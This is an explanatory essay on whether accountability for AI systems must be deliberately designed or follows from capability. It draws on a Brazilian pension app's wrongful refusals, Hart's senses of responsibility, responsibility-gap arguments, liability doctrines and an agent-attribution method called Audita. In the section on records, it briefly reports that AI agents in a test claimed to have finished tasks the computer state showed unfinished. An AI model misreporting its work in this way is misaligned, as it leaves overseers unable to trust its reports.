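# Whether Accountability for AI Systems Has to Be Designed or Follows from Their Capability

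## What accountability is and how it could depend on capability

Accountability for artificial intelligence (AI) systems concerns who must explain what a system does, to whom, and what can happen to whoever gives a bad explanation. Lawyers and scholars of public administration have long studied this problem for officials, companies and governments, and philosophers have studied the conditions under which anyone can answer for anything. AI systems raise the problem again because they now make many decisions that no person reviews beforehand. Some writers expect that someone will answer for these systems more or less automatically as the systems grow more capable. Others think nobody will unless institutions arrange it. They disagree partly because people use "accountability" for several different things.

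### A refused pension

In February 2025 Josélia de Brito, a 55-year-old former sugarcane worker in north-east Brazil, applied for her retirement pension through Meu INSS, the app of the country's National Social Security Institute (INSS). Her claim was rejected at once because the system had classed her as a man. According to Rest of World's *Brazil’s AI-powered social security app is wrongly rejecting claims* (2025), applicants can appeal to an internal board, but only through the same app, and replies take 278 days on average. De Brito cannot read and depends on her daughter to file her claims. She got her pension in March, but only because she knew someone at the national confederation of agricultural workers. Her case went straight to the directors of INSS, who found and corrected the mistake.

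Most writers on accountability now start from the definition given by Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body that receives the actor's account. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

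In de Brito's case, the actor is INSS as the deployer (the organisation that puts the AI system to use), and perhaps also Dataprev, the state-owned company that built the app. For Bovens, an actor can be an organisation or a person. The forums include the appeal board, the courts and the Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), which audits the Brazilian government. On Bovens's view, a journalist can also be a forum, though the obligation to answer one is informal.

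The case is weak on the obligation to explain. A spokesperson told Rest of World that every automated decision rests on specified legal criteria and follows clear rules. That describes the system in general but doesn't explain why it classed this applicant as a man. Under Bovens's stricter standard, an actor that gives information to the public at large has not yet accounted for its conduct to anyone in particular.

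The audit court provided the questions and judgement. According to the newspaper Correio da Manhã (2025), the court's auditors examined claims that INSS staff had refused by hand in 2023 and claims that the system had refused automatically between January and May 2024. They found faults in 13.20% of the manual refusals and 10.94% of the automatic ones. The software did slightly better than the clerks on this measure, but that did not reduce the need for someone to answer for its mistakes. As a consequence, the court ordered INSS to ensure within 180 days that no benefit was granted or refused without a proper entry in its task-management system. Grupo JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* describes a later audit in which the court found that the goals of shorter queues and faster decisions were still only partly met.

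Bovens insists on the last element, consequences, while some scholars think reporting and debate are enough. For him, consequences need only be possible, because that possibility distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanction" because it would exclude bodies such as ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but still get results.

De Brito got a correct outcome with very little accountability. The directors corrected the mistake because an acquaintance had reached them. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) explicitly requires something missing from her case, that the actor recognise the forum's authority over it. Without that recognition, there is only "grace-and-favor reporting", a phrase the paper takes from the political scientist Richard Mulgan.

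Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, points out a difficulty with this. If accountability requires the actor and the forum to agree that an explanation is due, a president could escape accountability merely by denying that one is due. She answers that Bovens describes established practices and says little about how they begin, and that a demand nobody yet accepts can start one. She thinks accountability for algorithms is at that early stage, with the actors, forums and norms still unsettled.

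### Responsibility, blame, compensation and transparency

"Responsibility" is a broader word than "accountability" because it covers any outcome or duty that properly belongs to someone, whether or not anybody can enforce it. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of responsibility in the 1960s with a story about a drunken sea captain who loses his ship and everyone else aboard. Karin Boxer discusses the story in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The same four senses apply to the refused pension.

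| Sense | The captain | The refused pension |
|---|---|---|
| Role-responsibility: the duties of a position | The safety of passengers and crew is his job | INSS has the job of deciding claims correctly |
| Causal responsibility: bringing something about | His drinking sank the ship, or the winter storms did, as he maintains | A mistake in the app led to the refusal |
| Liability-responsibility: being open to blame, punishment or a claim for damages | Criminal and civil courts both find against him, and the deaths are on his conscience | Officials may deserve blame, and INSS may owe money for the delay |
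| Capacity-responsibility: having the abilities that answering for oneself requires | His doctors think him sane enough to answer for what he did | Officials and engineers have these abilities; whether software could is in dispute |

Causal responsibility is the least demanding of the four, since even a storm or an app can have it. It still matters because a forum that cannot connect an actor to an outcome will find it hard to hold that actor accountable. Software failures show that causal responsibility can differ greatly from the other three. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, recalls the first Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost in 1996 after a subroutine failed to convert a number too large for its format. The direct losses came to about $370 million. The inquiry board spread responsibility over programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and project managers,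 and no individual took the blame. Kroll nevertheless counts the European Space Agency as responsible, and says that blaming the development organisation as a whole changed engineering practice significantly.

Hart's third sense covers both blame and compensation, which people often confuse. To blame someone is to judge that she acted badly, that she knew or should have known what she was doing, and that she could have done otherwise. Compensation moves the cost of a harm from the person who suffered it to someone else. In the captain's story, one set of proceedings finds him guilty of negligent conduct and another makes him liable for the lives and property lost. The law can also require compensation without fault, since under strict liability a defendant must compensate for harm however careful it was. Under negligence, by contrast, the claimant must prove that the defendant took less than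 reasonable care. Novelli and colleagues give strict liability as an example of being accountable without being morally responsible.

An organization can also pay compensation without explaining what happened. If INSS paid de Brito for her lost month but said nothing about the cause, she would still lack the explanation that Bovens's definition requires. A court case can provide both, but a quiet settlement may provide only compensation.

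Transparency is the other concept often substituted for accountability. Bovens regards open information as a precondition for accountability, since it gives a forum information to examine but does not oblige any forum to examine it. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) puts the related terms in order, starting with transparency, which means that relevant information about a system is available, followed by interpretability, which means that people can understand that information. The paper argues that neither has much effect unless somebody can call an organisation to account for failing to provide it.

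The Brazilian case supports them. INSS's own auditors examined 261 automatic refusals and traced 110 of them to information that applicants had entered in the form's extra fields, which did not match their attachments or the government's records. The auditors also found that INSS documented its automated decisions poorly. Publishing the app's source code would have done little to fix either problem.

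### Capability, autonomy and operational influence

Discussions of AI often use "capability" for three separate properties. Capability in the strict sense is what a system can do, measured by the tasks it completes. Autonomy is how far it acts without human direction or approval. Operational influence is how many consequential actions it takes in practice, and how much depends on them.

Meu INSS is weak by the first measure, since it could not draft a pension reform or argue an appeal. It reads uploaded documents with image recognition and language processing and compares the contents with government records. *Balancing efficiency and public interest* (Nicolás and Sampaio, 2024) studies it as an automated decision-making system with the social security regulations built into its evaluation of each request. Within this narrow task it has a good deal of autonomy, because a refusal can go out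 before any official has seen the claim. Its influence is also very large. According to the news site Anota Manaus, INSS processed 2.2 million requests automatically in 2023, 70% more than the year before. That influence also depends on the stakes of each decision. Aroldo Cedraz, the member of the audit court in charge of the case, pointed out that a wrongful refusal can put at risk the subsistence of the applicant and her dependants.

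A leading language model that a lawyer consults about a single pension appeal is far more capable than the Brazilian app. It can do almost everything the app does and much more. But it has hardly any autonomy, because the lawyer decides what to file, and its influence reaches only one client. If INSS gave the same model authority to decide claims, its autonomy and influence would increase sharply while its capability stayed the same. A model that only advises can also gain influence without any formal autonomy. If the whole legal profession started filing whatever the model drafted, much would depend on it even though a human signed every page.

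The claim that more capable systems will be more accountable could be about any of these properties. Capability limits the other two, since nobody can usefully delegate a task to a system that cannot do it, but the deployer chooses where to set them within those limits.

### Four ways accountability might follow from capability

The idea that accountability follows from capability covers at least four different claims.

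The first claim, about agency, is that whatever can act can thereby answer for its acts. It draws on Hart's idea of capacity-responsibility. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces to Aristotle the idea that a person answers for her actions because she can grasp the considerations that bear on them and direct her own behaviour. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, treats the ability to explain oneself as a rational being, by offering a justification or an excuse, as the most basic kind of responsibility. The explanation can be a poor one as long as it is intelligible as a reason. Someone who says that the wind blew him into a passer-by has explained the collision only as one would explain the movement of an object. Children gain this ability gradually, over a widening range of things they do, which gives the agency claim some appeal for machines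 that are also improving by degrees.

The ability Gardner describes belongs to the actor alone, but accountability also needs a forum, and it may not need that ability at all. Cane (2016) argues that the responsibilities of public office rest on authority and power rather than on physical or mental capacity. A minister answers for a department because of the office, including for decisions she never heard about. On that view, a very intelligent system has no responsibilities of this kind unless it holds an office, and an institution has many of them even though it has no mind of its own.

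The second claim is that greater power brings a greater duty to answer, which most people find hard to deny. Johnson describes the purpose of accountability as constraining the exercise of power. Novelli and colleagues see it as a counterweight to delegation, so that whoever hands over a task can check how the other party carried it out. The power in question is closer to autonomy and operational influence than to capability. By this reasoning, INSS has a greater duty to answer than the lawyer with the better model.

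The third claim is a prediction that courts, markets and regulators will produce accountability as capability grows. It does not follow from the duty claim, though people easily infer it. The duty claim is about what ought to happen, and it can be true even if no forum has the information, standing and means to make a powerful actor answer. Power can equally help an actor avoid answering. Bovens's history of the word illustrates this. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to declare what they owned, and royal agents listed it in the Domesday Books. The most powerful man in the country received accounts from his subjects. Citizens now expect their rulers to answer to them, but this nearly complete reversal took centuries.

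Brazil's social security agency, INSS, added AI to its app in 2018, and its automated decisions had passed two million a year by 2023, but the audit court's deadline for proper records did not fall until September 2025. One agency is weak evidence of how quickly institutions catch up in general, but it shows that AI can become influential well before they do, even in a country with a working audit court. Inferring the prediction from the duty requires another premise about what makes institutions act, such as lawsuits that win damages, customers who leave or voters who complain. The prediction could also come true without the duty, if companies gave accounts only because staying silent would hurt them more.

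The fourth claim is that more capable systems are easier to hold to account because they can explain and record more. Kroll argues that records matter in general, because a forum that reviews conduct afterwards needs evidence of how people built a system and how it ran, particularly where nobody could write down the correct rule in advance. A system that logs every step and answers questions in plain language might leave a better record than a tired clerk does.

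But accountability could also become harder as systems become more capable. Williams and colleagues note that the most interpretable models are the simplest, such as those whose output changes at a constant rate with each input, and Johnson stresses that even the programmers of a system that learns from data may not know exactly how it reaches its results. Fluent explanations also raise Gardner's problem, because a log can record what caused a system to produce a refusal without giving anything that counts as its reason. And the poor records at INSS had little to do with capability, since a computer can easily record an automatic refusal, but the institute had not made sure that this was done.

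The four main positions differ over these claims. Those who think accountability has to be built accept the duty claim but reject the prediction, because they expect responsibility gaps, cases in which an AI system causes harm and no human meets the usual conditions of responsibility. Those who think existing law already assigns responsibility accept the prediction, which they expect to come true largely through the courts. They do not need the agency claim, because they expect people and companies to answer for the systems. Those who think capable AI systems could answer for themselves accept the agency claim, and they also need something like the records claim, since a forum would have to check what the system told it. Those who consider some systems too autonomous for any scheme accept the duty claim but think nobody could meet the duty for those systems, where they reject both the prediction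 and the records claim.

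## The case that accountability has to be built

People who think accountability has to be built expect that, without deliberate arrangements, nobody will answer for much of what AI systems do. They give three main reasons: people lack control over machines that learn, the software industry's habits and contracts shield it from blame, and AI produces decisions faster than institutions can explain or correct them.

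### Control over machines that learn

The best-known argument for the position, from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the idea that it is fair to hold someone responsible only if she had control over what happened. Matthias takes control to mean that she knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had alternatives to choose from.

With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who had control. It describes what the machine will do in normal use, so an operator who follows it can predict the results and accepts responsibility for them. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible.

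Matthias then imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss. In a second version, the vehicle steers itself. It stores a video image of each stretch of ground with an estimate of how hard it was to cross, and it avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. It still falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that caused the fall. The programmer can reply that the method was sound, that he implemented it correctly, and that the decision depended on images the vehicle collected after landing. Neither of them had the control that responsibility requires, and there is nobody else to hold responsible.

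Matthias thinks programmers have gradually been losing control in this way. Someone who writes a conventional program line by line can explain every step, and every error is hers. With an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules, she no longer controls the order in which the program runs, but she can still read and correct the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numerical weights that she cannot interpret, so she can only test it and watch. A reinforcement learning system improves by trial and error while people are using it, so she has to permit the mistakes it learns from. An autonomous agent also acts out of her sight, and she may hear about a mistake only long afterwards.

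He concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. Moral practice and legislation would therefore have to change.

One reply is that the maker of a self-adjusting lift can predict how often its lifts will perform badly, even if it cannot predict which passengers will get stuck. Matthias rejects this in a footnote, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out any particular error. That is a fair point about blame for a single incident, but a company that knows its error rate has chosen how much risk to impose on other people, and a forum can ask it to justify that choice. Matthias also concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without proper warnings. For most of the paper he treats moral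 and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is, since strict liability does not depend on control. Some philosophers go further and deny that there is any gap.

The argument also relies heavily on machines that keep learning during use, as the Mars vehicle does. Most language models do not, because their weights stay the same after release. The gap would not arise for many of today's systems if continued learning were its only source.

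### Four gaps instead of one

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that learning is only one source of responsibility gaps and that Matthias described only one of four types. He described the culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame for a harm that people could have avoided. In their example, the driver, the car maker, two software suppliers, the other drivers whose data shaped the system, and the agencies that set standards and license drivers all contributed to a crash involving an automated driving system. Each may have a legitimate excuse, because none of them could have predicted or prevented the crash alone.

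The moral accountability gap concerns ordinary explanations between people. A doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis may be unable to tell her patient why she reached it, even if the diagnosis is right and nobody is to blame. The public accountability gap arises when officials can no longer explain a decision to citizens. Much of the discretion that case managers had over benefit claims has passed to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors and whom the public rarely sees. Meu INSS, the Brazilian pension app that rejected Josélia de Brito's claim, likewise moved the first decision on many claims from a clerk to software.

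The last gap, in active responsibility, arises before anything has gone wrong. Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals, and people who build AI may not know they have it or may lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a technology manager who sincerely believes that her products make life more comfortable and that limiting their effects on users' privacy is not her job.

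They call Matthias's view "fatalism", partly because large bureaucracies left nobody to blame long before machines could learn. They also think people can close some of the gaps without making the technology easier to understand. For example, a military commander who deploys a weapon knowing it is unpredictable can fairly be blamed if it kills civilians, even if nobody can explain how the weapon works.

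They therefore want organisations to design for "meaningful human control". One of its conditions, "tracing", requires that for each relevant action of a system, at least one person involved in its design or use understands what the system can and cannot do, recognises that others may rightly call on her to answer for the action, and is capable of fulfilling her role. If, as Matthias concludes, nobody has the knowledge and control that responsibility requires, an organisation can sometimes give them to someone before it switches the system on. Naming a person without giving her the knowledge would only make her a scapegoat, and experiments on human reviewers give reason to doubt that the knowledge alone is enough.

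### Four barriers in the software industry

Helen Nissenbaum reached a similar conclusion in 1996 without assuming anything about learning machines. She identified four barriers that keep people from answering for the failures of computer systems. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revised her argument for machine learning.

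She called the first barrier "many hands". Companies assemble software from parts written by different teams and firms, and run it on other firms' hardware, so the immediate cause of a failure is often far from the decision that led to it. Machine learning has added more steps between the two. A company may take a general model that another firm trained, adapt it to its own data and use it for a purpose the original developer never considered. If the result discriminates against some applicants, the fault could lie in the original data, the adaptation or the choice to use that model for the task. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such a harm as a solvable technical problem, but an injured person can hardly solve it alone.

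Bugs are the second barrier. Programmers have long described them as a natural hazard of any large program. This excuse is more plausible for machine learning, because every statistical model makes some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector that is 94% accurate in testing. If it misses a tumour, the developers can treat the error as part of the expected 6%. If its accuracy falls after release, they can call that a bug too, even if their own negligence caused it.

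The same detector illustrates the third barrier, the computer as scapegoat. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The detector's developers could blame its mathematics by pointing out that it performed within its guaranteed margin of error, but someone decided that this margin was good enough. Manufacturers can also scapegoat the user, which Cooper and colleagues think happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

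The fourth barrier, ownership without liability, comes from contracts and political influence. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products, while their terms of service disclaim liability for damage those products cause. Some also cite trade secrets when independent auditors ask to examine a system. Matthias has moved toward this view, arguing in an interview with The Irish Times (2023) that anyone who wants to close the gap has to take on firms such as Google and Apple, as well as rich people who "can afford to ignore every rule".

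Nissenbaum's argument would hold even if Matthias were wrong about control. If a developer understood its system completely, these barriers could still stop an injured person from finding out whom to question or from getting an answer.

Cooper and colleagues attribute the barriers to the way companies produce and sell software, and to the mystique that surrounds it. They do not think the barriers are necessarily inherent in software. Their best evidence is that the field came to expect developers to look for bias in their models and correct it, when researchers could have dismissed unfair results as the unavoidable product of historical data. This is encouraging evidence about professional expectations, but it does not show that anyone harmed by a biased model received an explanation or any money. To secure those, Cooper and colleagues want standing institutions with the power to call people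 to account, standards and audits at each stage of development, and strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. Under strict liability, that party would have to compensate the victim even when nobody could prove who was at fault.

### Decisions grow faster than the means to answer for them

Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* adds a problem of volume to the two earlier arguments, which apply even to a system that makes few decisions. The lag is the growing gap between how fast AI multiplies important decisions and how fast institutions can govern them. It arises because automating one more decision takes few extra resources, while a person may need to examine each disputed decision individually.

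Organisations often respond by keeping a human reviewer formally in charge of more decisions than she can properly examine. The American health insurer Cigna reportedly used a system called PXDX that let its doctors reject claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Patients got vague letters and could dispute a denial only through an appeal process.

In economics, elasticity is how strongly one quantity responds to changes in another. The article uses "accountability elasticity" to mean how much an institution's capacity to explain, intervene, hear challenges and correct mistakes grows as its AI system's capacity to act grows. The article gives no formula, but the simplest would divide the percentage growth in the institution's capacity by the percentage growth in the system's.

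In an invented example, a benefits office has ten reviewers who each work 480 minutes a day. With 600 cases a day, they have 8 minutes for each. After the office brings in an AI system, its caseload rises a hundredfold to 60,000, which leaves 4.8 seconds per case. Doubling the reviewers to 20 raises that to 9.6 seconds. Review capacity has then grown by 100% and the caseload by 9,900%, so the elasticity is about 0.01. (Economists often compare logarithms for changes this large, which would give about 0.15.) At an elasticity of 1, the office would have 1,000 reviewers, enough to keep 8 minutes per case.

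The example assumes that a person must look at every case, which is more than accountability requires. If applicants dispute only 1% of the 60,000 decisions, the original ten reviewers again have 8 minutes for each dispute. But this works only if people who receive wrong decisions can dispute them. De Brito could not have filed an appeal without help, and an answer would probably have taken months. A low dispute rate can mean that the system is accurate or that people have given up.

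Stanford Law School gives examples but does not measure any institution's elasticity, so its argument shows that accountability can fall behind, but not how far it usually does. Software could also strengthen accountability, for instance by sorting appeals or reconstructing how a decision was made. Still, an organisation gains directly from faster decisions and often gains little from better appeals, so there is no reason to expect it to invest equally in both.

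### What a designed scheme contains

Designing accountability means settling at least five things in advance: who has the right to decide, what records to keep, at what points action pauses, which forum can examine the evidence, and what remedy that forum can order.

Decision rights determine what a system may do alone, what it needs approval for and who can stop it. Brazil's pension agency, INSS, could let the app refuse a kind of claim without a clerk only after a named official has approved automatic refusals for that kind. Under the tracing condition, that official would also have to know the app's weaknesses and accept that she might have to answer for its refusals.

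Records should show what a system did, on what information and under whose authority. A system's own report of its work is not enough. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test of AI agents in which some reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise.

Pauses matter most for agents. A person used to approve each step of many tasks, but an agent can finish every step before anyone sees the result. Stanford Law School therefore wants designers to decide beforehand where an agent must stop and wait for a person's judgement. Pauses could also help with simpler systems. Many of the automatic refusals at INSS came from form entries that conflicted with other records. If the app had passed on every such conflict, a clerk would have seen those claims before the refusals went out. Each pause takes time, however, and an organisation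 that adds too many will leave its reviewers with a few seconds for each case.

An appeal board or auditor needs a right to evidence that does not depend on the goodwill of the organisation it is examining. If a supplier can cite trade secrets, that right has to be in law or in the contract from the start. A public agency has the most bargaining power to negotiate access before it buys the system.

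The remedy has to address both the harm to the person and the process that caused it. INSS corrected de Brito's record and paid her pension, but a full remedy would also require finding out why the app had classed her as a man and whether it had done the same to others. Money alone may change little because, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out, some companies can easily afford any fine or compensation.

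### Reconstructing what AI agents did

Engineers have the most to offer on records. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose a way to work out which AI agents caused a harm and which were at fault. They have in mind factories where AI models direct fleets of robots. After an accident, the robot's vendor, the model's provider and the factory's operator would have reason to blame one another. Ordinary software logs would not settle the dispute, because they do not prove who wrote an entry or whether someone has deleted one.

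In Audita, every agent signs each message with a cryptographic key, cites the earlier messages it is acting on and states the effect it intends. The system regularly seals the messages with a digital fingerprint, so that anyone can detect later changes. After an incident, it first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest set of actions that would have had to be different to avert the harm, and reruns the events to check. Each agent receives a score from 0 to 1:

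responsibility = 1 / (number of actions that had to differ + number of other facts held fixed)

Suppose two agents each send a command that is enough on its own to ruin a batch of goods. Both commands would have had to differ to save the batch. No other facts need to be held fixed, so each agent scores 1/2. The scores measure degrees of responsibility, so they need not add up to 1. An omission, such as a supervisor's failure to order a halt, also counts.

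In this scheme, an agent that is a cause of harm is culpable only if it also broke a duty that someone had registered for it. The final verdict covers duty, breach, causation and harm, as in a negligence case.

Du and Chen first tested Audita on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems. A planner divided up the work, three solvers attempted it, an aggregator combined their answers and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen introduced faults and measured how far each method's scores were from the correct ones. Audita's error was 0.159 without the answers to the problems and 0.170 with them. Using a language model to read the log and identify a culprit gave an error of 0.589. The next-best method used Shapley values, a standard way of dividing credit among members of a team. Its error was 0.223, though it did better than Audita on the smallest of the three models tested.

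They also built a benchmark of simulated robot accidents, based on patterns in 42 public accident records, and Audita made no errors on it. In 300 simulated accidents for which nobody was responsible, it blamed nobody. The language models acting as judges named a culprit every time, although their instructions allowed them to answer "none".

These results are less impressive than they look because the correct scores come from the same theory of causation and duty that Audita applies. On an outside benchmark of 184 logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 41% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for language-model judges. Audita also misses whatever agents do outside the recorded channel, and Du and Chen have not tried it on physical robots or in a working factory.

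Another of their findings supports the case for design more directly. When they kept the causes of the incidents the same and changed only the registered duties, the verdict on culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. Even a perfect record of an incident could not show who should have checked what, so somebody has to decide that beforehand. A verdict against a software agent also doesn't establish which company must answer for it, or to whom. Du and Chen intend the verdict as evidence for people and courts to use in their own judgements.

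### Whether the claim is trivial

One could object that it is trivial to say accountability for AI has to be built, because legislators, judges and professions created every existing form of accountability.

The position holds that accountability arrangements must be made specifically for AI and must exist before the harm occurs. This makes it more than a truism, since someone who relies on existing law can agree that people designed negligence law and still expect courts to use it to identify the right defendant after an AI accident, without special preparation.

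The claim about timing is strong for records and pauses. A court can order a company to hand over its logs, but it cannot recover logs the company never kept or pause an action an agent finished months ago. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that liability does not cover risky conduct that has caused no provable harm. The claim is weaker for compensation, since a court can decide after the event who pays.

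The need for AI-specific arrangements is harder to establish. Responsibility spread across many people and disclaimers of liability are common problems with software of every kind, and bureaucracies can leave nobody to blame even without computers. The Brazilian audit court's order that INSS properly record every grant and refusal makes as much sense for a clerk's decisions as for the app's. Ordinary rules of public administration might be mostly sufficient for a system like Meu INSS if somebody enforced them. Special rules are easier to justify for agents that take long sequences of actions and give one another instructions, because a general duty to keep records does not specify where such a sequence must stop or how to prove which agent sent a command.

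The position would turn out to be wrong if courts regularly identified who should answer for harm from AI systems, using general law and whatever evidence companies keep for their own purposes. They would have to do this for people like de Brito, who lost a month's pension, as well as for companies that can afford to sue.

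## The case that existing law already assigns responsibility

Many lawyers and some philosophers think that a person or company is usually responsible for what an AI system does, and that ordinary law can already hold them to account. Courts have long dealt with dangerous products, careless employers and agents who make promises in someone else's name. On this view, AI systems do not need a separate accountability scheme. The philosophers argue that the responsibility gap Matthias described does not exist, is harmless or is sometimes even welcome.

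### Philosophers who deny or discount the gap

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that learning machines create a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises Tigard's main argument as a dilemma. If we can trace a machine's harm to a human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame, then nobody deserves blame, and it would be a mistake to insist that somebody must, as it would be after a lightning strike. Tigard adds that moral responsibility is flexible enough to accommodate new technology.

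This is a good reply to anyone who thinks every harm needs a culprit. But unlike a lightning strike, the machine's release was someone's decision, and most people who worry about the gap only want that person to answer for it. The dilemma also assumes we already know whether anyone can trace the harm. For Josélia de Brito, whose pension claim the Brazilian app rejected, finding out who had made the mistake was most of the difficulty.

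Peter Königs (2022) accepts that gaps may arise but thinks "we need not be too concerned about them" (quoted in Champagne 2025, *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*). In Königs's view, a gap can arise only when no one's carelessness or malice caused the harm. A manufacturer who skimped on testing remains blameworthy no matter how independently the machine behaved, so manufacturers still have a reason to be careful.

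Champagne objects that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is. But if Königs is right that careless people remain blameworthy, the expected bad effects do not follow, even if we call the situation a problem. Champagne also argues that engineers cannot foresee or limit what a truly autonomous machine does. He means autonomy close to free will, which is much stronger than acting without human approval. He admits that learning machines, such as Matthias's lifts, have predictable tendencies.

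His objection about evidence is more serious. People normally suspect a manufacturer of negligence because of a harmful malfunction. If nobody can connect the malfunction to anything the manufacturer did, the accusation fails, even if the manufacturer was careless. Königs's reassurance therefore depends on whether an injured person can prove carelessness afterwards.

Danaher goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves justified regret. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients faces such a choice. She can pretend there is no conflict, accept responsibility along with the distress, or delegate the decision. Delegating to another person only moves the distress, as happened when Facebook hired moderators to look at traumatic material. A machine feels no distress, so delegating to it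 could spare everyone, but only if people stop tracing the choice back to a human. Danaher restricts the argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and he warns that people who delegate too often may lose the ability to make moral decisions.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replies that hospital managers who let a machine allocate resources are as responsible for the result as if they had made the allocation themselves. Danaher answers that two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field can be right to delegate the decision without being responsible for where the arbitrator draws the line.

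The comparison helps Danaher less than he thinks. An arbitrator can give reasons, and a court can sometimes overrule him. If the managers replace him with a machine, they may escape blame for a death, but they can still owe the family an explanation of why they chose that system and what it takes into account. Danaher accepts part of this, since he wants open discussion before anyone delegates a tragic choice. He also suggests social insurance funds to compensate people whom the delegation harms unexpectedly, which somebody would have to set up. In any case, many AI errors involve no tragic choice, including the one that affected de Brito, who was entitled to her pension.

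### How the law reaches the people behind a tool

The legal version of the position does not depend on settling this dispute. Many legal rules ask what the defendant intended, so a company might hope to avoid them by giving the work to software that has no intentions. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose to prevent this with two techniques that the law already uses for people and corporations. A court can ascribe an intention, treating someone who knew that an injury was practically certain as if they had intended it. Or it can apply an objective standard, which compares the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what the defendant was thinking.

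Ayres and Balkin also explain why a defendant's state of mind sometimes matters in law. An American public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility. Without that rule, people might keep quiet for fear of being sued over an honest mistake. Ayres and Balkin see no reason to extend the same leniency to an AI program, which has no liberty to protect and no fear of lawsuits.

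Suppose a pharmacy's website has a chatbot built by a software company, and a customer falls ill after following the chatbot's advice about a dose. The customer could rely on several areas of law.

- **Negligence.** The pharmacy may have taken too little care in choosing or supervising the chatbot, and the software company in training or testing it. The court examines what their staff did and what they should have foreseen.
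- **Product liability.** The maker of a defective product must compensate the people it injures. For a design defect, American courts commonly weigh the dangers of the design against the cost and usefulness of a safer one. Lawyers have long disputed whether software is a product, though the European Union's new Product Liability Directive says that it is.
- **Agency law.** A principal is bound by what an agent does on its behalf. If the chatbot agrees to a refund, the pharmacy cannot escape by saying that no employee knew. A Connecticut statute already provides that electronic agents can form a contract that no individual has reviewed.
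- **Vicarious liability.** An employer must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Ayres and Balkin want a similar rule for AI, because a company should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing a person with a program.

None of these requires the customer to show what the chatbot intended. But Ayres and Balkin mostly describe what the law should do. Vicarious liability ordinarily requires that an employee has committed a wrong, and a program cannot commit one in law, so a judge would have to extend the doctrine. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) also relies on agency law to attribute AI conduct to people, and it offers factors for deciding when a particular doctrine should treat that conduct as intentional. These extensions are modest compared with writing a new code for AI, but courts would still have to adopt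 them.

Defamation shows what an objective standard can do and where it falls short. If a language model invents a criminal record for someone, Ayres and Balkin would compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist. Its developer would need to choose training data carefully, test the model, filter harmful output and warn users, and a warning would not excuse a bad design. Firms that adapted the model or offered it to the public would have duties that matched their roles. Ayres and Balkin mention Mark Walters's suit against OpenAI, which he brought after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because Walters had not shown that the company was negligent. Existing law gave Walters a defendant to sue and let the court examine its conduct, but he recovered no damages.

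In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) tries to give these doctrines a common basis in how machine learning works. Engineers must choose an objective before a system can learn. People then select training data, decide where to deploy the system, write prompts, and respond or fail to respond to harm. Because humans make deliberate choices at every stage, Hilbert thinks courts can trace those choices and divide liability according to how specific each person's intention was and how foreseeable the harm was.

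The chain of human choices behind an AI system is real, but it does little by itself to settle who is responsible for a harm. Training a model to predict the next word is a deliberate choice, but a court can infer almost nothing from it about one dangerous answer to one customer. Courts have to rely mostly on foreseeability, as they already do in negligence cases. Hilbert considers existing law sufficient for most cases but lists four remaining gaps: dividing liability among many contributors, proving fault inside an opaque model, dealing with harms that appear only after deployment, and finding remedies that keep up with the technology. Others cite many of the same difficulties when they argue that accountability has to be designed.

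### Blame and compensation need different information

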